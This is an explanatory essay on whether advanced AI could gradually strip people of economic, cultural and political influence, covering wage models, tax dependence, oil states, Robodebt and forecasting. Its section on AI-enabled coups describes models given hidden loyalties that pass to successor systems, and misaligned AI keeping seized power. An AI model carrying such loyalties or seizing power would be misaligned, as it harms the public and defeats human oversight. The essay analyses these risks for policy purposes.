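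Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the work that only people can do. It also pushes people out of the automated tasks to compete for the ones that remain. Investment in more machines helps workers, because all those machines are worth more when people are there to do the remaining tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Workers stay scarce, and earn more than machines do, as long as

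K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Once the condition fails, people and machines compete for the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines able to do about 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Workers are scarce as long as the ratio of capital to labour is higher than the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they can't, which starts at about 1.6. If nobody built any more machines, workers would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks. Output would then be about 31% higher than at the start, but wages would be about 64% lower.

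In practice people would keep investing, so the simulations let the amount of capital grow.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in step with output, which rises about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
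| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then slow progress on the rest | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse, even though the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. Wages can rise again if AI also speeds up research. If land or minerals are scarce, wages eventually fall to what capital earns, even if some tasks always remain for people.

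Societies could also reserve some work for people, such as the work of judges or priests, even when machines could do it. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. But a government that slowed automation to maximise wage growth would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have produced. Such a policy would be hard to sustain if rival countries did not slow automation too.

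The model assumes a pace of automation and works out the consequences, so it is not evidence that AI will advance at that pace. A lower labour share also does not always mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced the labour share could raise wages. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and critics of the disempowerment argument emphasise the question of who would own the AI.

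### Culture

Until recently, people created all culture and passed it on, which limited how harmful an idea could become. A movement that persuaded its followers to starve would soon die out. AI systems can now write songs and news, choose what each person sees, and act as companions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ideas could spread because AI systems reproduce them effectively, even if the people who adopt them do badly. For example, a media company that earns money from attention could use AI to make its programmes more addictive.

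*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment would begin with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results, but cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin evidence for such large effects. Culture also has no measure equivalent to the labour share, so people might struggle to tell whether they were losing influence over it or disliked how it was changing.

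### Why the state might need people less

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made European rulers depend on their subjects. Rulers needed money and soldiers, so they had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and those people gained rights in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could reverse this process, because a state that gets its money and force from machines has less need to bargain with its citizens. A government that orders police to fire on a crowd now depends on officers who might refuse, but AI-controlled weapons might not refuse. AI could also write and apply laws too complicated for citizens to follow or challenge.

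Tilly explains how people gained rights, but they may keep those rights after the original reason for them is gone. Britain, France and the United States all ended conscription without giving up elections, although their armies still needed volunteers.

Taxes are the easiest part of this argument to quantify. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that governments get more revenue from labour taxes than from any other source. In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, the government taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%, and has no other taxes.

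| | Labour share of 60% | Labour share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on work | 60 × 0.30 = 18 | 10 × 0.30 = 3 |
| Tax on capital | 40 × 0.20 = 8 | 90 × 0.20 = 18 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 21 |
| Part that comes from work | 18 ÷ 26 ≈ 69% | 3 ÷ 21 ≈ 14% |

Total revenue falls by about a fifth because the government taxes capital more lightly than labor. A higher tax on capital, of about 26%, or economic growth of about 24% could make up the loss, but neither would make the government depend on workers again.

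Suppose that neglected schools later reduce everyone's wages by a tenth. With a labour share of 60%, the government would lose 1.8 out of 26, or about 7% of its revenue. With a labour share of 10%, it would lose only 0.3 out of 21, or about 1.4%, so it would have much less financial reason to repair the schools.

The government would still have reasons to maintain them, because it also wants to win elections and avoid unrest. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who pay little tax on work but do vote. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He alludes to the American politician Mitt Romney's complaint in 2012 that 47% of Americans paid no income tax. Those Americans could still vote. The example also leaves out taxes on spending, which people would keep paying as long as they had money to spend.

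A government might also struggle to tax AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that gets its AI from a foreign company. Profits worth about 13% of the country's output go abroad untaxed every year, and a tax on robots does not cover them. A levy on digital services recovers some of the money. A country that cannot collect such taxes would be poorer, but it might depend more than before on what its citizens still earn.

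### What oil-funded states suggest

Governments that rely on oil revenue are the closest comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states, and have argued since the 1970s that these governments are less accountable because they do not need to tax their citizens.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that no authoritarian country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. One analysis that combined 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. But researchers disagree about how oil has this effect, which seems to have emerged only after the 1970s. According to a Brookings review of Ross's book on the subject, oil-rich developing countries were about as likely as others to have authoritarian governments until 1980.

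In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. According to a summary by Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, they used longer historical records and concluded that resource extraction does not make democracy less likely. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, later used better data on government income and found a large effect, which came from changes in government revenue rather than from the country's resource income as such. That fits the AI argument fairly well, because the argument is about where governments get their money.

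According to Ross's review, oil's most robust effect is to help existing autocracies survive. There is less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, the effect that Kulveit and colleagues' argument would depend on in much of the rich world.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was a full democracy long before it found oil, as an article on the economics site VoxEU points out, and it saves oil profits in a public fund. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, also counts Botswana among the successes. Norway's voters are not powerless, but *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* found that those who think the government spends too little of the oil wealth have probably contributed to a decline in political trust.

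Established democracies would enter an AI economy in a position more like Norway's than Saudi Arabia's, which makes the oil comparison less alarming for them. But Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army throughout the oil boom. No oil state has shown what happens when a government can do without its people in all these roles at once.

Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison, but write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run.

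### Richer, but with less influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy in the tax example grows from 100 to 600 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers still earn 60 in total, so they are no poorer, but the owners of capital, or their AI systems, now decide what most of the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and people might not notice it, or might not mind.

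Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure what they need. AI-run companies might, for example, outbid them for land and energy, as rich newcomers can price locals out of a town. This would happen only if people's incomes and political power fell so far that wages, investments and the state could no longer protect them. Economic growth alone would not guarantee that protection, because some resources are limited.

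Even relative disempowerment could be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way to regain it. They add that dependence alone is not disempowerment. People depend on the electricity grid, for example, but can still vote to change who runs it.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people might welcome a world that benevolent AI systems ran well. Whether losing influence would be a catastrophe therefore depends partly on people's values. 80,000 Hours is also very uncertain how likely such a future is.

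Even a gradual loss of influence could take only five to ten years, according to an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that Mowshowitz quotes. That would give voters perhaps two or three national elections in which to respond.

### How losses spread

People usually rely on one part of society to correct another. Voters pass laws against companies that mistreat workers, and newspapers expose governments that lie. Kulveit and colleagues claim that this defence fails if all the parts weaken at the same time.

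Suppose that self-driving lorries replace most drivers, and the drivers campaign for a law requiring a person in every cab. The companies that own the lorries can outspend them on lobbying and advertising. The treasury relies on those companies' taxes, and many voters read in an AI-written news feed that the law would raise food prices, which may be true. A generation earlier, a drivers' strike could have emptied the supermarkets, but a strike would no longer do that. The drivers' economic loss has reduced their political influence, which makes it harder for them to win laws that would help them recover.

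Plenty of evidence shows that companies use money to influence laws and public opinion. The claim that each loss of influence would make the next more likely, until nobody could reverse the process, is a prediction. The same connections can help people recover, since a government that still answers to voters can tax the companies and pay the drivers. Critics expect people to resist in such ways long before they lose the power to.

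### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different, "accumulative" route to catastrophe without a takeover, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little damage but the total can be enormous.

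Her scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and news have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals hack household devices. Mass surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Distrust caused by fake news makes the unrest worse. Governments struggle to organise a joint response while they face crises and failing infrastructure at home, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

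Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which many ordinary AI systems each damage particular parts of society, and the damage builds up as those parts affect one another. She contrasts this with takeover stories, in which the trouble starts with one superintelligent system, spreads through nearly everything and accelerates quickly.

Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from Kulveit and colleagues' in that things go visibly wrong and society breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where nearly everything could appear to go well, with profitable companies and efficient public services, while people lose their influence over both. This could happen without a sudden disaster, but only if AI can replace people in almost every important role. Kasirzadeh's scenario does not require such capable AI, but it does require a trigger and a chain of failures. Better computer security and backup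 power might break that chain, but they would not help a driver whose work is no longer needed.

Some events in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment have happened separately. One failed power station can overload others, and automated trading can amplify a small error. Governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against opponents and activists. The combination of these events, and especially the permanent collapse, is hypothetical.

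Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years.

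## Would people and institutions stop a gradual loss of influence?

The gradual scenario can happen only if people fail to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued that its proponents have mostly left out how people might stop it. He said that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes the loss worse. But job losses, for example, can also provoke a strike, which can lead to a law that slows automation.

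### How resistance might begin

Jedlička begins by observing that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them may organise before it can, and voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand limits on it even if the layoffs had another cause.

Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, and imagines a political conflict between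 "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

Personal experience of AI could lead people to protect it or to resist it. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. People who grow up with such companions may want to protect them. Others may feel that AI systems watch them or tell them what to do, and the psychological theory of reactance predicts that people who sense a threat to their freedom will try to restore it.

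He also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere in the same way. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules for AI. Early decisions can also have lasting effects. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and most British trains still run on the gauge it chose.

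These mechanisms lead to Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. The social singularity is the point at which people react strongly enough to the expected approach of that threshold to redirect AI's development or use. It could come before the technological singularity and might even prevent it, in which case the prediction of all-powerful AI would have prompted the reactions that made it false.

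The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters won limits on AI, but they had leverage because the studios needed scripts. By Jedlička's account, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to suppress any revolt, and a strike by people whom nobody needs would achieve little.

Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, which makes his point about expectations important. People who act on a forecast can use their bargaining power while they still have it, and the 2026 backlash in law and elections suggests that some have begun to. But lock-in can also work against them, because a ministry that has rebuilt its payments around AI is very hard to change.

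Jedlička does not claim to predict how such conflicts would end. A failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. His paper shows that the scenario leaves out many ways people could change course, but not how likely they are to do so in time.

### Do existing laws already do the job?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks society already has most of the tools it needs. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an unscientific myth that rests on three mistaken beliefs: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires of their own, and that superior calculation would give them unlimited physical power.

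Mueller sees AI as a collection of separate applications, each subject to its own laws and institutions. For example, copyright law covers the data companies collect to train models, and the US Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine. In Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he said that computer scientists are often poor judges of technology's social and political effects because they focus on how it works and neglect its history and social setting.

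Mueller's points about desires and physical power are objections to an AI takeover. The gradual scenario doesn't require AI to have either, though it does require AI general enough to do most jobs. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller also says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. But in the gradual scenario, each system may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so the people able to reprogram it would have no reason to.

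Sector-by-sector regulation can also miss a gradual loss of influence. A medical regulator can reject an unsafe diagnostic tool, but it has no duty to ask whether people are still needed across hospitals, banks and ministries. Legislatures could consider that question, but they would need officials who understood the systems well enough to change them.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments would gradually lose such officials. Visible crises would draw money and experts away from long-term work. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive compared with AI, so officials would delegate more and become less able to challenge the results. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions and high-impact problems are guaranteed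 attention. But this is a short workshop paper whose model assumes a self-reinforcing decline, so the dates are not evidence that real institutions would decline this way.

### How Australia corrected Robodebt

Australia has already had to correct a harmful automated system on a large scale. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, not machine learning.

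From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. From 2016, a computer system made most of these comparisons and sent the letters, with little human checking. When the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips, which could be years old, the system spread the annual income evenly over the period of work shown in the tax records, often the whole year.

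Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She earned A$26,000 in total, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand money back, and she would have to prove that she did not owe it. At its height, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously sent in a year.

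In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. From the end of 2016, journalists and a volunteer campaign called NotMyDebt publicised false debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the government could not establish a debt by averaging alone. The government continued the scheme and did not file an appeal, which could have led to a binding court ruling.

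Litigation finally stopped it. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped two women sue in the Federal Court. The government dropped the first woman's debt, which left the court little to decide. That November the government conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. This was more than three years after the automated system began and about five years after the lawyers' warning.

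In May 2020 the government promised refunds. The Federal Court later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A new government elected in 2022 set up a royal commission, which reported in July 2023. Some of the harm could not be undone. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt claims.

Robodebt is evidence against the idea that people keep their rights only while the economy needs their work. Many of the victims were poor or unemployed and could not have threatened a strike, but courts, publicly funded lawyers and voters still helped them.

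However, correction took years even though the error was easy to explain. Anyone with the payslips and a calculator could show that a debt was wrong, and the government could stop averaging without interrupting anyone's benefits. The lawyers would have had a much harder case if the debts had come from a model whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct, and if the agency could no longer pay benefits without it.

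### Would people still earn a living?

People can resist more easily if they have an income that does not depend on those they are resisting. Many economists expect work to keep providing such an income. Their argument, which Barnett (2025) summarises and then challenges in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is that over two centuries automation has generally created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed, and average wages have risen. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, adds that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones.

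Under the principle of comparative advantage, people could find work even if AI did everything better. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce either 100 technical drawings or 20 translations, while a person can produce either 1 drawing or 2 translations. The AI system is better at both tasks, but it gives up 5 drawings for each translation it produces, while the person gives up only half a drawing. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in translation.

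If the person translates for an hour, the AI system saves six minutes, enough time to make 10 drawings. If drawings sell for $2 each, those six minutes are worth $20, so the system's owner can pay the person almost $20 an hour and still gain.

This works because AI time is scarce. An employer would pay at most the price of the AI time that the person's work saves, so if companies build many more data centres and an hour of AI time becomes ten times cheaper, wages fall too.

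| | AI time is scarce | AI time is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of AI time | $200 | $20 |
| AI time saved by an hour of human work | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Highest hourly wage | $20 | $2 |
| Hourly wage needed to live on | $10 | $10 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in both columns, but in the second their wage no longer covers food and rent. Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper. If the wage a person needs to live on fell to $1, the worker would be as well off as before. Comparative advantage fails to secure a living wage when the price of AI time falls faster than the prices of the things people need. Housing and energy might stay expensive because they depend on limited land and power.

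*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses. Horses still have some uses, mostly in entertainment, but there are far fewer of them than there were before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above a given level.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about wages, using a long-run model of the economy. As computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This need not cause mass unemployment. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because it is not important enough to justify the computing power (Fortune, 2026).

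But in the same model, workers' share of national income approaches zero. If everyone went on strike, the economy would hardly suffer. People could therefore keep their jobs, and perhaps earn decent wages, while losing the influence that came from being needed.

Some kinds of human work might stay valuable longer than others. One candidate, discussed in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, is "relational" work, where customers are paying partly for the human connection. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people could remain the final checkers of AI's work, because unchecked mistakes expose companies to liability. But it calls the human advantage provisional, since AI may learn to do more of the checking.

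### Would owners stay in charge?

People could also live on income from what they own. Today all companies ultimately belong to people, so even if AI did all the work, human shareholders would receive the profits and could replace the managers.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital would not keep people in charge. He compares human owners to the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, but factories and railways created new kinds of wealth, much of which went to newcomers. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had lost its dominance, in many countries without violence.

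Buying a share of everything would not fully solve the problem, because the fastest-growing companies are often new and closed to outside investors. Owners also cannot capture all the value they help create. For example, an industrialist who rented land for a factory knew much better than the landlord what the site was worth, so he kept part of the gain.

Small leaks add up. Suppose that people begin by owning everything, and that in each round of investment 1% of their share passes to AI systems. After n rounds their share is

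0.99ⁿ

which falls below one half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners have usually kept less than half of new value. If people's share halved in every round, it would be below 1% after seven. They could still get richer if the economy grew fast enough.

Readers on the forum LessWrong debated the comparison in comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. One said that the heirs of the nobility still live very well. Another replied that this is true only of the surviving British peerage, and that most of the old landowning class is gone.

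A more important difference is that the aristocracy lost its wealth to other people, whereas AI systems cannot legally own property. Humanity as a whole could lose its share only if governments changed this or if AI systems controlled wealth through companies or people acting for them. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build AI agents that pursue long-term goals independently of people. He would prevent AI populations from emerging that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

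His argument about management is stronger because it does not require AI to own anything. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and usually step in only to prevent the worst abuses. If AI systems ran companies faster than any shareholder could follow, people might keep their shares and dividends but have little say over what the companies did.

Many people own hardly any capital, so they would depend on redistribution, which AI could make very cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that governments could pay everyone a basic income from AI wealth, and calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1% of their wealth would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This assumes extreme growth, but it shows that poverty in such an economy would be a political choice.

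Voters can choose redistribution only if they still control the state. Owners would also depend on the state to keep their shares. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes a hypothetical war in which the government needs the owners' factories. The owners have no army and do no essential work, so the government seizes their shares, and the same AI systems keep working as before.

### What if people use AI to seize power?

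Mueller complains that fear of AGI diverts attention from what people do with AI. But people could also use AI to take away others' influence. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state.

In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Coup leaders who could use obedient AI systems instead of troops would not face that kind of refusal.

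Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Someone at an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty, which the models could pass on as they helped build their successors. Or one group might have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

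*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that such a regime could last, because it might be able to make its AI supporters permanently loyal, which no ruler can do with people. Better surveillance would help it watch its opponents, though it could also help a democratic government discover a plot in time.

This threat undermines most of the defences that sceptics of the gradual scenario rely on. Jedlička's protesters would face security forces that could not change sides. Robodebt ended because the government conceded in court, and the full inquiry began only after voters replaced that government. A ruler with an obedient AI civil service could ignore the judges and postpone the election. So anyone who thinks the real danger is people misusing AI has less reason to trust that institutions will correct a gradual loss of influence.

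Gradual automation could also make a coup easier. Each decision to replace some soldiers or officials might be lawful and save money, but together these decisions would leave fewer people who could refuse an order. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to rely on their AI systems to seize power and could not easily have people keep those systems in check at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they might keep the power for themselves.

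No one has carried out such a coup, and it would require AI that could replace far more soldiers and officials than it can now. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments forbid AI systems to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and give more than one institution access to the most powerful systems. A leader would have less power to reject these rules while the army and civil service still consisted mostly of people.

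## Would slow adoption and ordinary safeguards keep people in charge?

Courts, regulators and voters have a better chance of correcting harmful uses of AI if those uses spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and transform the economy over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

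They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on people and institutions, not as something like a new species that decides its own future. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduced the argument to the claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that the many steps in between give people many chances to change the result.

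### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages and list what slows each one.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
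| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Products must be reliable, and improving them takes real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits must change |

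Crowding around popular ideas has delayed AI before. Researchers neglected neural networks, on which today's systems run, for decades.

The second stage is slow because a model can be capable without being reliable. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Developers also need people to use a product before they can find and fix its faults. Self-driving cars took so long partly because companies could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

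Adaptation usually takes longest. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Some organisations hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

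But slow institutions don't always protect people. An agency that takes 20 years to adopt AI may also take years to correct or remove a harmful system, as Australia's government did with Robodebt.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deploying an AI model is different from its diffusion, or spread into everyday use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but many will ignore it or use it for trivial things. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

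They expect even slower adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex system, designed to warn hospitals about sepsis, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

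AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can use ChatGPT right away without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures differ so much that the two surveys probably defined use differently. But if doctors are consulting chatbots on their own, the hospital's slow purchasing rules do little to limit AI's influence.

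Hours of use can also understate AI's influence. In April 2025, journalists noticed that the Trump administration's new tariffs resembled what popular chatbots recommended when asked to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI for this. If it had used AI, a few minutes' use could have affected the world economy. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

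Economic statistics had not shown a transformation by the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Radiologists' employment and pay were still rising, ten years after Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. This fits the essay's prediction, but economic statistics respond only at the last stage of the process and would reveal little about a few officials or generals who had started to rely on AI.

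### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when people talk about "intelligence", they confuse capability (what a system can do) with power (its ability to change its surroundings). A chess program can beat every human player and still have no power outside the game. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems may keep getting more capable, but want people to prevent those capabilities from giving the systems power.

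They call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent. In their view, there is no single scale of intelligence that could rank a mouse, Einstein and a future machine. Human ability is also not fixed by biology. A doctor today has much the same brain as a doctor in 1800 but can cure far more people because of antibiotics, scanners and two more centuries of research. If AI is another such tool, it also makes people more capable, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI.

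The AI Futures Project answers the point about measurement by comparing Mozart with a tree shrew and by citing a partly joking paper from 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person, because size might mean height, weight or volume.

The argument about tools is stronger, but it holds only as long as people contribute something. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Computers then improved until the person added nothing. Narayanan argues in his slides that the computer's advantage in chess comes from computation and that most tasks are different. In medical research, for example, the limit is often missing knowledge, and a faster AI would still have to wait for experimental results.

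People may also voluntarily give power to a capable system. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take most decisions out of the hands of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and raises the question of what work would be left for human brains. A chief executive who accepted nearly all of a system's recommendations would formally be in charge, but would need enough independent knowledge to recognise a bad one.

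### Can AI outpredict people?

The essay makes two predictions that could show whether human ability is close to a limit. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance decides much of what happens, and that good forecasters already predict most of the rest. Faster calculation gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

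AI systems have since become nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, where a score below zero means the professionals won. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in the summer of 2026. The second score is too close to zero to show that the professionals were better forecasters, though four of the ten still beat every bot.

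*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for both people and machines. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, and has also worked with an AI forecasting company.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Institute's claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. It points out that the Institute last collected its human forecasts in 2024. Those forecasters mostly worked alone, though teams usually do better, and they rarely updated their answers. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

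Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given (1 would be a perfect match). In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the human or AI forecasters with enough ForecastBench results to test had reliably beaten those prices.

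The prediction has held so far, because AI has matched people but not meaningfully outperformed them. But it looks less secure than it did in 2025. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) said he had not found a decisive refutation, but expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. In a follow-up, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he gave about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond the best human forecasters.

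Even Alexander's optimistic estimates leave much of the future unpredictable. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He estimates that an AI system near the limit of what is possible would, on average, give it between 54% and 62%. That advantage is enough to make money, but not to foresee everything an opponent might do.

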